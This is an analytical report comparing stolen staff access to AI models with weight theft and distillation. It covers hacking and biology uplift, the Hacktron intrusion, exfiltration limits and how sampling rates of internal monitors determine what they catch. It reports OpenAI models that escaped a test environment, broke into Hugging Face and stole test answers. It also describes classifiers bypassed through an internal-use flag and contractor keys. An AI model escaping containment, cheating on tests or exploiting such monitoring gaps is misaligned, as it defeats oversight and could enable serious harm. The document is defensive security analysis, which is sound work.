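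The public has also sometimes gained access to similarly capable models soon after a restricted one appeared. UK AISI ran models ten times each through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview finished three runs and GPT-5.5 finished two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.5 was generally available, as Schneier (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. The Discord group that reached Mythos Preview in April therefore had only about a month in which it could have used an advantage in hacking ability over the public.

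Models differ more in writing exploits than in finding flaws. Schneier also mentions a smaller, cheaper model that matched the leaders at finding flaws when the user gave it more structure to work in. ExploitGym, a test by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and three other institutions, starts from the other end. It gives a model a known flaw in popular software and asks for a working exploit. It has 898 tasks, and simonw quotes these results from May 2026:

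| Model | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6.0% |
| Every other model tested | Fewer than 15 each | Under 1.7% |

Opus 4.6 was in the last group. If GLM-5.2 is slightly weaker than Opus 4.6, it would probably solve less than a tenth as many tasks as Mythos Preview. So an attacker who needs new exploits, not just help using known ones, still has good reason to want a frontier model. The low scores may understate the ability of Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often stopped early after classifying a flaw as unexploitable.

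A stronger model also needs less human help. In an earlier experiment by Mohan Pedhapati, one of the Hacktron researchers, Claude Opus wrote an exploit for an outdated version of the Chrome browser's engine. VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* reports that this took about a week, some 20 hours of human guidance and $2,283 in AI costs. Three months after Pedhapati wrote about that experiment, his *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* described GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra attacking a recent version of Chrome with only limited guidance. Many criminals can afford a few thousand dollars, but 20 hours of an expert's time is harder to get.

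Removing safeguards does not make a model more competent. Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* describes hackers who had to check Claude's work because its reports of getting into systems were sometimes false. A helpful-only version of the same model would probably make the same mistakes.

A stolen staff login might save an attacker a good deal of trouble when attacking live targets. When Claude models broke into real systems during the tests that Anthropic disclosed in July, they used basic techniques, which an open-weight model might also manage. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked this behaviour, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in that being true, but safeguards plausibly stop many straightforward attacks when nobody is trying to get around them.

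### Claude's part in the Hacktron intrusion

Hacktron's route into OpenAI's staff accounts began with an exploit that Claude wrote. *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the order of events. Hacktron's work supports both sides of the argument.

On 23 July Claude Opus 4.8 found the missing security fix in the forum's software. The next day it wrote an exploit that worked only with a standard protection switched off, and several more sessions failed to get around that protection. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening, and the researchers gave it the same problem. Within three hours it had an exploit that worked on their own computer, and by morning it had adapted the exploit to the forum's software. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, also describes the successful work as taking one night.

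Trent reports that Opus 5 refused to write exploits against live remote systems. The researchers still got a working exploit, and they controlled OpenAI's forum by 06:00 UTC on 25 July. Any delay from the refusal must have fallen within that night, so a helpful-only version of Opus 5 would have saved this team a few hours at most.

Opus 4.8, by contrast, seems to have failed through lack of ability rather than unwillingness, since it had already written a partial exploit. A helpful-only version would probably have got stuck in the same place. The researchers needed a stronger model, and they had one only because Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening. An intruder with a suitable staff login might have been able to use Opus 5 earlier, while it was still in internal use.

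SecurityWeek reports that, in a test by Anthropic, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at turning them into exploits. An intruder with access to Mythos 5 could therefore have had more help than Hacktron got from Opus 5.

It is unclear how much the Hacktron case reveals about what ordinary customers can do. *How Good Is Opus 5 For Cybersecurity?* (Veiseh, 2026) describes several access levels for Opus 5. Anthropic lets users at every level look for flaws in source code, but its classifiers block penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. SecurityWeek reports that they also block exploit writing, yet Opus 5 wrote an exploit for Hacktron the night the model was released. Either the classifiers missed it, or Hacktron had vetted access that allowed it. If Hacktron had vetted access, its success would reveal little about how well the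 public safeguards work.

The researchers were also experts. Hacktron wrote that "skilled human guidance remained important", and the strategy came from the team. Cornelißen adds that the models usually needed only a day or two to adapt the exploit to a new target, so once the first version worked, the experts' work could be reused on other targets. A novice with the same model might not have thought of attacking the forum.

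### Biological weapons

Safeguards block more in biology than in hacking. UK AISI found that jailbreaks were often much easier to find for other kinds of harmful request than for biological ones. Companies have put more work into biological safeguards, and subjects with fewer harmless uses may be easier to block. A security professional may need a working exploit for a legitimate test, but few customers need detailed help with a dangerous virus.

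UK AISI also measured how much models help people without a scientific background write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because odds are not the same as chances, if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this would mean about 34% of the model group did.

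This result measures all the help a model gives beyond what the internet offers, not what stolen access adds to a jailbreak or an open-weight model. An open-weight model could supply part of the same help. UK AISI first saw models write feasible protocols in late 2024. If open-weight models trail by four to eight months in biology, as they do in general ability, they would have reached that level by about mid-2025.

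Open-weight models may trail closed ones by more in biology. UK AISI describes early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can stop a model from learning dangerous skills while it keeps useful ones, though it is uncertain how well this works in practice. If developers of open-weight models adopt it successfully, a model retrained to stop refusing would still lack the dangerous skills, and a helpful-only model at a company like Anthropic would become more valuable to an intruder.

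People with little skill benefit most from a model without safeguards, because they are the least able to develop a jailbreak that takes an expert 7 hours. But they probably can't break into an AI developer either, so they would have to buy a login or know a corrupt employee. A state or a well-funded group could probably get a login, but its experts could also easily spare a day to develop a jailbreak. Stolen access to a helpful-only model therefore matters most to the fairly small group of attackers who can get a login more easily than a jailbreak.

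How long the attacker needs the model also matters more in biology. Laboratory work often goes wrong, and much of a model's value may lie in working out why. On UK AISI's troubleshooting questions, human experts scored 44% and the best models scored a little over 80%. By mid-2025, models also outperformed experts on questions that included photographs of the kind a novice might take in a laboratory. An attacker who wants this help for months might prefer a weaker open-weight model that nobody can take away, because a stolen session may last only days and a developer can ban a jailbroken account at any time.

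The benefit of an unreleased model's greater capability is harder to judge. The best public models already beat experts on many written questions, and practical obstacles such as materials, equipment and manual skill remain whichever model the attacker uses. A stronger model could still help with problems that experts have not solved, but this would mainly interest attackers who already have a working laboratory.

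### Missing safeguards or a stronger model?

The source of an intruder's gain depends on how capable a model the task requires. In the table, "public model" means the best model sold to the public.

| The task is within reach of | What a stolen login adds |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model | Little beyond convenience |
| A public model, but no open-weight model | Missing safeguards, if jailbreaking is hard |
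| An internal model, but no public model | Capability, plus missing safeguards if the model would otherwise refuse |
| No existing model | Perhaps partial help |

Breaking into companies through known flaws belongs in the first row. Writing new exploits is moving from the third row to the second as public models improve. Much of the biological help that worries developers may already be in the first row, though data filtering could keep some of it in the second.

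If an attacker would still want the stolen model with all the public safeguards in place, at least part of the gain comes from its greater capability. Hacktron's researchers would probably still have wanted a stronger model, since refusals barely slowed them down. A novice seeking help with a virus would have little use for a stronger model that refused every question, so that person's gain comes from the missing safeguards.

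The gains from a helpful-only model and from a more capable one are both temporary. A helpful-only version of a model adds little once open-weight models match that model, as they now roughly do Opus 4.5 at hacking. If the usual lag holds, this takes four to eight months from release, and perhaps longer for a model as far ahead as Mythos. A capability lead lasts only until a public model catches up, and GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos Preview in about a month. A model that the company never releases could keep its lead for longer if competitors also hold back their models.

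An intruder would gain the most from a model that is both unreleased and missing its safeguards. The OpenAI models that escaped their test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face had reduced refusals and no production classifiers. One of them was a prototype more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. They stole the answers to the test they were taking, ExploitGym. Because capability and missing safeguards were combined, we can't tell from the incident which mattered more. An intruder with access to these models might have been able to direct them at a chosen target. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted research access to it, according to Fortune (2026). A researcher's login that might have opened it in early July would therefore probably not have worked by the end of the month.

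## How does stolen access compare with stolen weights?

Stolen weights are worth more to most attackers than stolen access, because the developer can't take them back. But stolen access is probably easier to get, and some of the strongest defences against weight theft do nothing to stop it.

| | Stolen access | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Skill needed | Enough to take over a suitable login, or money to buy one | Usually more, since the thief must reach the weights, get a huge file out and run it |
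| Data that must leave the company | Megabytes of text | About a terabyte for a model with a trillion parameters |
| Who pays for computing | The developer | The thief |
| Can the developer end it? | Yes, once it notices | No |
| Can the developer see the use? | Yes, if it keeps and checks records | No |
| Can the thief retrain the model? | Usually not | Yes |
| How far can it spread? | To people who share the login | To anyone who gets a copy |
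| How long does it last? | Until the login stops working | Indefinitely, though the model ages |

Most of these differences depend on whose machines run the model. With stolen access, the developer can read the prompts and cancel the login, but it can do neither once a thief is running a copy of the model elsewhere.

The ability to retrain the model matters most to someone who wants harmful help. A thief who copies the weights of an ordinary public model can remove its safeguards by retraining it, as people already do with open-weight models, so the thief doesn't need the helpful-only version. An intruder with a stolen login can use only whichever version the account has access to.

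Stolen access saves an attacker the cost of running the model, but that cost is small. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a stolen model would cost less than $5 per million tokens. Someone who steals the weights also avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who wants a few hundred answers might still prefer a login, because running a model with a trillion parameters requires a server with about a terabyte of fast memory and a person who can set it up.

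A thief can keep using a stolen copy of the weights, but the copy doesn't improve. If open-weight models catch up in the usual four to eight months, it loses most of its advantage in that time. While it works, a stolen login could give an intruder access to each new model as the company builds it, but the intruder may lose that access at any moment.

### How much data has to leave

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), each stored in one byte. The file is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, copying it takes:

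8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

A million tokens of text, at about four bytes each, come to 4 megabytes, or 32 million bits, and take about a third of a second to send over the same connection. Slowing the connection makes stealing the weights much harder but barely delays the transfer of text.

| Connection speed | One terabyte of weights | A million tokens of text |
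|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 0.03 seconds |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 0.3 seconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 32 seconds |

Real models can be larger. CyberScoop reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, copying the model at 100 megabits a second would take about 62 hours. A thief could shorten the transfer by compressing the weights, with some loss of quality.

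Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold its weights. Its security systems can block unusually heavy traffic. Anthropic expected eventually to set the limits low enough that even a thief who had seriously compromised its other systems would find it very difficult to take the weights undetected. It did not publish the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

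This defence is valuable because it can still work after an intruder gets in. There is no obvious equivalent for stolen access, because a model endpoint is meant to send text out and an intruder's answers are no larger than an employee's. Limiting how many prompts each account can send would slow down a long project, but a single dangerous answer may take only a few kilobytes.

### What the security levels protect

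RAND defines five security levels for model weights, each matched to one of the classes of attacker described earlier.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop from stealing the weights |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Lone professionals |
| SL3 | Crime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

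A developer's security level doesn't measure how well it prevents stolen access, because the 2024 RAND report that defined the levels covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. RAND called the misuse of legitimate interfaces important but left it out of scope. A developer could therefore reach security level 4 (SL4) and still have an endpoint that accepts requests from anyone with a researcher's session token.

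Stolen access and stolen weights need different defences. RAND's SL3 measures include "copy-resistant interfaces", which let people use a model without being able to copy its weights. Someone with a stolen login can still send prompts through such an interface, just as an employee would.

Other measures help against both. The next table includes measures that Anthropic described in 2025 and some that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend for protecting research ideas. The right-hand column is an assessment of how much each would hinder an intruder who only wants to use the model.

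| Measure | Effect on weight theft | Effect on stolen access |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Strong | Almost none |
| Two people must approve access to weights | Strong | None, because the endpoint has already loaded them |
| Copy-resistant interfaces | Strong | None |
| Only approved software on staff computers | Some | Some, because it can block infostealers |
| Stricter control of changes to systems | Some | Some, because it makes classifiers harder to switch off |
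| Dividing the network into separate parts | Some | Some, if the endpoint is in a restricted part |
| Insider-threat programmes | Some | Some, especially against employees who sell logins |

The measures that protect against both stolen access and stolen weights mostly make it harder to get into the company or move around inside it. Anthropic wrote that its more than 100 security controls cover an attack from the first entry to the removal of the weights, so many of them should also hinder someone who only wants to use a model. The measures that protect only the weights apply near the end of a theft, when the thief tries to read the file or send it out, which an intruder who only sends prompts doesn't need to do.

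At the highest security levels, a company could protect against both stolen access and stolen weights by keeping its most dangerous models on a network that ordinary staff accounts can't reach. But RAND points out that developers usually need their models to be available online, which limits how far they can isolate them.

### Distillation: copying a model through its answers

Distillation falls between stolen access and weight theft. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) defined it as prompting an AI model to generate outputs that can serve as training data for a different model. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about competitors who distil a developer's models without permission.

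An unauthorised distiller starts with access to the developer's model, so the weights stay with the developer, which can also see the prompts. But the distiller ends up with its own model, which the developer can't switch off. The copy is imperfect, and the distiller still needs a model to train and the computing power to train it. According to Anthropic, Claude's safeguards don't transfer to a model that another company distils from it.

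In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, Anthropic had detected further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It published these figures for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
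|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Some of these exchanges may have had little to do with training. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges for training, but if it didn't save them all, the total overstates how much of Claude's output it learned from.

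The distillers also relied on the trade in stolen accounts. Anthropic says they generally got access through resellers who use stolen keys as well as thousands of fake accounts. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes the distillers as part of a larger grey market that serves Chinese students, programmers and hobbyists. The resellers also sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers. Uren therefore doubts that US restrictions short of an outright ban would do much.

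Anthropic's experience with Alibaba supports that view. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Cutting off a thief who has one employee's login is easier than cutting off a company that runs thousands of fake customer accounts.

The US government has made similar accusations. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, warned that distillation could also strip away a model's guardrails (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In September a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named the first four companies in the table, along with MiniMax and StepFun, and described distillation as the core of how they build models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). On 30 September OpenAI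 also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

China's government rejects the accusations. In July its Ministry of Commerce argued mainly that the US has no actual evidence or legal basis, and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models (CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). In September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

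The companies have said much less. Alibaba had not responded to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Moonshot did not reply to CyberScoop in July before the site published its article, and none of the six companies in the advisory commented to The Next Web.

Outsiders can't fully check either side's claims. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses, payment patterns and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It has described this evidence but not published the underlying records. The ministry's point about American companies is weaker than it sounds, because a company can train on an open-weight model's answers, where the licence allows it, without using fake accounts or stolen keys.

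The evidence is weaker for Kratsios's accusation in July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for this and that some credited the model's technical innovations. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, just over two weeks after the US government lifted the export controls that had made Anthropic suspend Fable. That left little time to train on Fable's answers, although Moonshot might have collected some before the suspension. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot's traffic went mostly to Opus, an older and weaker line of models.

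### Could an intruder distil an internal model?

The distillation campaigns Anthropic describes targeted publicly available models. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use. A stolen staff login could give a distiller access to a model that its competitors can't buy.

The difficulty is volume, since a single account making one exchange a second would need almost five years to match Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. But the first DeepSeek campaign that Anthropic reported involved only about 150,000, which would take less than two days at that speed. Anthropic has also found in its own research that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns it detected. That many prompts might look strange coming from an ordinary employee, but an account that runs automated tests could plausibly send them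 every day.

Safeguards can deter distillers. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. A helpful-only model would remove that obstacle. Distillers have also worked hard to recover Claude's full reasoning, which customers see only in summary. If a developer's internal tools display that reasoning in full, a staff login would make it easier to obtain.

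A competitor that secretly used a researcher's account for two days might therefore collect enough data to permanently improve its own model through distillation. The improved model would be weaker than a copy of the weights, but limits on outgoing data would be much less likely to catch the theft. At 2,000 tokens each, 150,000 exchanges come to about 1.2 gigabytes of text, roughly a thousandth the size of the trillion-parameter model's weights.

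The joint advisory suggests that, while distillation is under way, developers give suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers who were wrongly suspected would also get worse answers and have no way to know. Altered answers would work against a staff account only if the company already suspected that account, and by then the company could cancel the login instead.

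### Research ideas as a third target

A stolen login may also expose algorithmic insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include a better way to prepare training data and a method that makes a trained model cheaper to run.

Such ideas can be extremely valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, in which better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a thief gained two years of such progress at once, it would need only an eighth as much computing power:

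2^(24 ÷ 8) = 8

Stolen weights are useful to anyone who can run them, but a stolen training method is useful mainly to someone who already has computing power, data and skilled engineers. A criminal who wants attack code would therefore gain little from a training method, while a competitor or a state could use the method in every model it builds afterwards.

Ideas are also harder to contain than weights. They exist in code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories, and some are short enough to explain in a conversation or read from a screen. Limits on outgoing data would not stop most of them from getting out. RAND's 2026 report therefore proposes five insight security levels, which add to the protections in the levels for weights. Its central principle is to divide information so that fewer people and systems hold a complete idea. At the top two levels, a company might need isolated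 buildings, government-standard vetting of staff and limits on researchers' travel.

The known intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic each exposed staff discussions or internal code, which are closer to algorithmic insights than to weights. An ordinary engineer's account can expose this kind of material even if it gives no access to an unrestricted model. A state-backed competitor might value the code and messages more than the ability to send prompts.

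It's hard to measure how much a competitor gains this way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek as a company that offset its lack of hardware partly with better algorithms. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for its model's final training run, but that figure leaves out earlier research. According to the US advisory, it also leaves out the cost of data from unauthorised distillation. DeepSeek's progress could have come from its own ideas, other companies' models or both.

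### Which threat should come first?

RAND gives priority to protecting weights for two reasons. Weights are the product of all the computing power, data and research that went into a model, so a thief gets the model without paying to develop it. They are also easier to protect than ideas or training data, because a company can keep them in a few places and few people need to read them. A developer with a limited security budget can therefore protect much of its investment by guarding the weights.

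A loss of weights is also permanent. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about models from Meta and Mistral. These cases show that a company can't recall a leaked model, but they are weaker evidence about theft, because a model can leak without a break-in.

The first argument for giving stolen access more attention is its likelihood. Outsiders have taken over staff accounts at OpenAI, and a small group used Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. None of the three known intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic appears to have reached weights. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers at Hacktron and Cathedral weren't trying to steal weights. But an intruder who only wants to use a model can stop several steps earlier than a weight thief.

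Stolen access also gets less attention in developers' plans. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic divided its new protections into those against jailbreaks and those against theft of the weights by non-state attackers. A hijacked researcher's account fits neither group well, because the intruder may not need a jailbreak and doesn't take the weights. The report also lists other ways to get persistent help with a weapon, including new jailbreaks and stolen weights, all of which Anthropic considered unlikely. Stolen staff logins are not on that list.

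One way to compare the two threats is to multiply how likely each is by how much harm it would do:

Expected harm = probability × harm if it happens

If weight theft would do 20 times as much harm as stolen access, the two are equal threats when stolen access is 20 times as likely. In the earlier worked example, a criminal group had a 0.5% chance of reaching a helpful-only model, so weight theft would be the bigger threat only if the same group had more than a 0.025% chance of stealing the weights.

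How much stolen access is worth compared with stolen weights depends heavily on what the attacker wants. For a state that plans to retrain a model and use it for years, a few days of access might be worth very little compared with the weights. For someone who needs working attack code once, the two could be worth almost the same, and the login is much less trouble. Protecting weights first makes sense when defending against states. Stolen access is probably the more urgent problem with criminals, who can buy a login but may struggle to steal or run a terabyte of weights.

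## Do weaker internal safeguards make a breach worse?

Weaker internal safeguards can make a breach worse. How much worse depends mainly on how many accounts can use an unrestricted model and what the intruder wants from it. The argument has three premises:

1. Outsiders will sometimes take over staff accounts.
2. Some of those accounts give access to an unrestricted model.
3. The missing safeguards would have withheld something useful from the intruder.

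If all three are true, relaxing safeguards on staff accounts adds to the expected harm from breaches:

Added harm = P(intruder reaches an unrestricted model) × (harm with safeguards missing − harm with safeguards in place)

The conclusion follows as long as both factors are above zero, so it could be true even if the added harm is tiny. The formula also leaves out the benefits of unrestricted models, which a developer has to weigh against the added harm.

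### Are the premises true?

The first premise has the best support, since Hacktron took over several OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026.

An outsider might also hijack an AI agent that is exempt from classifiers, by hiding instructions in something the agent reads (prompt injection). According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a biological weapon this way. One of its arguments is that if hijacking agents worked well, criminals would already be doing it on a large scale to get free computing, and nobody is known to have managed that. The same reasoning suggests that stolen credentials are a more realistic route, because criminals do steal and resell access keys in large numbers.

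The best evidence for the second premise is an incident that Anthropic disclosed in August. The Next Web reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key, then used models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which they could access without its biological classifiers for about two weeks. Nobody took weights or customer data. Thezvi adds that Anthropic reviewed the logs and thinks the risk was low.

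The model, the month and the length of access all match Bloomberg's story about the Discord group, so this may be the same incident. If so, the group had a model that lacked at least one safeguard, although the model may still have refused harmful requests. The people involved were contractors, so the case is weaker evidence about employees' accounts. But some of Anthropic's own teams also ran models without biological classifiers, under the internal-use flag.

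The third premise is less certain and depends on the subject. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons past an early set of classifiers. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, four succeeded on all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more.

Anthropic scored the answers by counting relevant details. Averaged over the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored 4.8 and a helpful-only model's answers scored 7.0. This gap probably exaggerates the safeguards' effect, because the contestants moved on as soon as they had a passing score and Anthropic chose which details to count from those that helpful-only models often give. Even so, the jailbroken answers scored higher on one question. UK AISI later found that good jailbreaks barely reduce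 accuracy, so the safeguards may mainly have slowed attackers down.

Anthropic has also written that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemistry and biology. This supports the idea that weaker internal safeguards make a breach worse, but Anthropic was judging the model's total help, not how much of that help an attacker could get by jailbreaking the safeguarded version. The idea often doesn't hold for ordinary cyberattacks, because an open-weight model would do nearly as well.

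### Could an intruder remove the safeguards anyway?

One objection is that safeguards on staff accounts make no difference against a serious attacker. An attacker who controls the servers can switch off the classifiers, and one who copies the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues use similar reasoning to leave most outside attackers out of their guide to risks from internal models. They argue that stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing the weights of a public one. That is reasonable for weight theft, where the stolen copy's safeguards hardly matter, but it doesn't apply to an intruder who can only send prompts, because that person has to use the model with whatever safeguards the company has in place.

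The objection therefore holds for only some intruders. If 30% of those who reach a model could also remove its safeguards, keeping the safeguards on would still make a difference in the other 70% of cases. The share who could remove them is probably high among intelligence services. It is probably low among people who buy a login, since none of the known intruders at OpenAI and Anthropic is reported to have reached the servers that run the models.

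However, a thief may not need control of a server to switch off a classifier, since Anthropic's internal-use flag was enough. It is unclear who can set that flag. If ordinary employees can, a thief with an employee's login might be able to as well, and leaving the classifiers on by default would protect very little. Refusal training is harder to remove because no setting controls it.

Better safeguards on staff accounts might also lead some attackers to try to steal the model's weights instead. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions this concern about other restrictions, such as stricter checks on customers, which make a copy of the weights more attractive by comparison. But an attacker who can get a login often can't get the weights, so this would only partly cancel the safeguards' benefit.

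### How many accounts have access?

Another objection is that very few accounts may be able to use an unrestricted model. Stix and colleagues describe how a company could share an internal model with all its staff, with selected teams or with a few individuals. The risk depends heavily on which option the company chooses.

Suppose *n* accounts can use an unrestricted model, and each has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that an intruder compromises at least one of them is:

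P(at least one) = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is about 86% for 2,000 accounts and 4% for 40. The 0.1% is assumed rather than taken from breach data, so the table also shows results for a chance ten times lower and ten times higher.

| Accounts with access | 0.01% a year each | 0.1% a year each | 1% a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 4% | 33% |
| 200 | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 2,000 | 18% | 86% | Almost 100% |

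Small reductions in the number of accounts with access help little when that number is large. An intruder needs only one account, so halving the number from 2,000 to 1,000 lowers the chance of an intruder getting in only from 86% to 63%. Halving it from 80 to 40 roughly halves the chance.

The objection is therefore a good one for a company that really does limit access to a few dozen people, but it is hard to know whether a company does. Anthropic mistakenly gave about 50,000 contractors access without biological classifiers, and The Next Web reports that the company's February assessment had not considered the contractors' platforms as a risk. Anthropic believes that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got hired by one of the contractors' employers instead of stealing an account.

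Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the chemical and biological risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low", even though its review found no clearly concerning misuse. The company seems to accept that wider access to an unfiltered model increases the risk, even if no one has abused it yet.

A forgotten group of accounts exempt from the classifiers also gives attackers a way to get dangerous answers without a jailbreak. Thezvi writes that if he heard someone had beaten the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had bypassed them rather than found a jailbreak.

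The number of exemptions may also grow. Anthropic wrote in February that it expected to give more of them to customers over time.

### What if the accounts aren't independent?

The calculation assumes that every account is equally likely to be compromised and that one compromise does not affect the likelihood of another. Both assumptions are unrealistic.

If a company cuts the number of exempt accounts from 2,000 to 40, an attacker who wants an unrestricted model will concentrate on those 40. Suppose this raises each account's chance of being compromised from 0.1% to 1%. The chance that at least one is compromised is then 33%, compared with 4% if each account's chance had stayed at 0.1%, and 86% with the original 2,000 accounts. The chance per account would have to rise to nearly 5%, about 50 times the original, before the smaller group was as exposed as the larger one.

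A rise that large is unlikely if most stolen logins come from infostealers, which collect whatever is on the computers they infect. It is more plausible if the attacker is a state that would have targeted the right researcher from the start, but removing other people's exemptions does little against such an attacker.

Accounts can also fall together, as the SSO flaw that Hacktron found at OpenAI showed. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a flaw that exposes every staff account at once, on top of the independent 0.1% for each account:

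P(at least one) = 0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ)

| Accounts with access | Independent compromises only | With a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 6% |
| 40 | 4% | 9% |
| 200 | 18% | 22% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 87% |

The shared flaw barely changes the chance of a compromise among 2,000 accounts, where one was already likely, but it more than doubles the chance among 40. However few accounts are exempt, the chance never falls below 5% unless those accounts use a separate login that the flaw doesn't affect.

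This result comes from adding a new way for accounts to fail. Correlation alone has the opposite effect. If each account still had a 0.1% chance of being compromised, but all 2,000 always fell together, the chance of at least one compromise would be 0.1% a year, compared with 86% if they fell independently. The average number of compromised accounts would be two a year in either case. But an intruder who only wants answers from a model needs just one account, so a large breach every thousand years would be much less dangerous than a small one in most years. For a company with a shared login, the chance that the login has a flaw therefore matters more than the number of accounts the flaw would expose.

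An intruder may also start in an ordinary account and move to an exempt one. Suppose 40 of 2,000 accounts are exempt, and an intruder in any of the other 1,960 has a 20% chance of reaching one of them. An ordinary account then leads to an unrestricted model with a yearly chance of 0.1% × 20%, or 0.02%:

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.999⁴⁰ × 0.9998¹⁹⁶⁰ ≈ 35%

Removing 1,960 exemptions would still lower the chance from 86% to 35%. It would not fall to 4%, because an attacker could still use the accounts of those 1,960 people to reach someone who has an exemption.

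### Does the company watch its staff more closely than its customers?

If the developer monitors internal use closely, it might catch an intruder in a staff account sooner than it would catch a criminal using a public account. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives the shares of internal traffic that Anthropic's monitors check. The right-hand column shows the chance that the monitors would check at least one of 300 exchanges if they sample at random.

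| Internal traffic | Share checked | Chance of at least one check in 300 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential actions in common coding tools | 25% | Almost 100% |
| Extended reasoning with signs of tool use | 5% | Almost 100% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 45% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, not consistently | 6% |

An intruder who has an agent attack a network is likely to fall into one of the first two rows. Someone who only asks a model questions about a virus would fall into the last row, and the conversation would probably never reach the monitors. By contrast, Anthropic's real-time classifiers check every exchange on the public models they protect. So for dangerous biology questions, the objection seems backwards, at least where staff traffic runs without classifiers.

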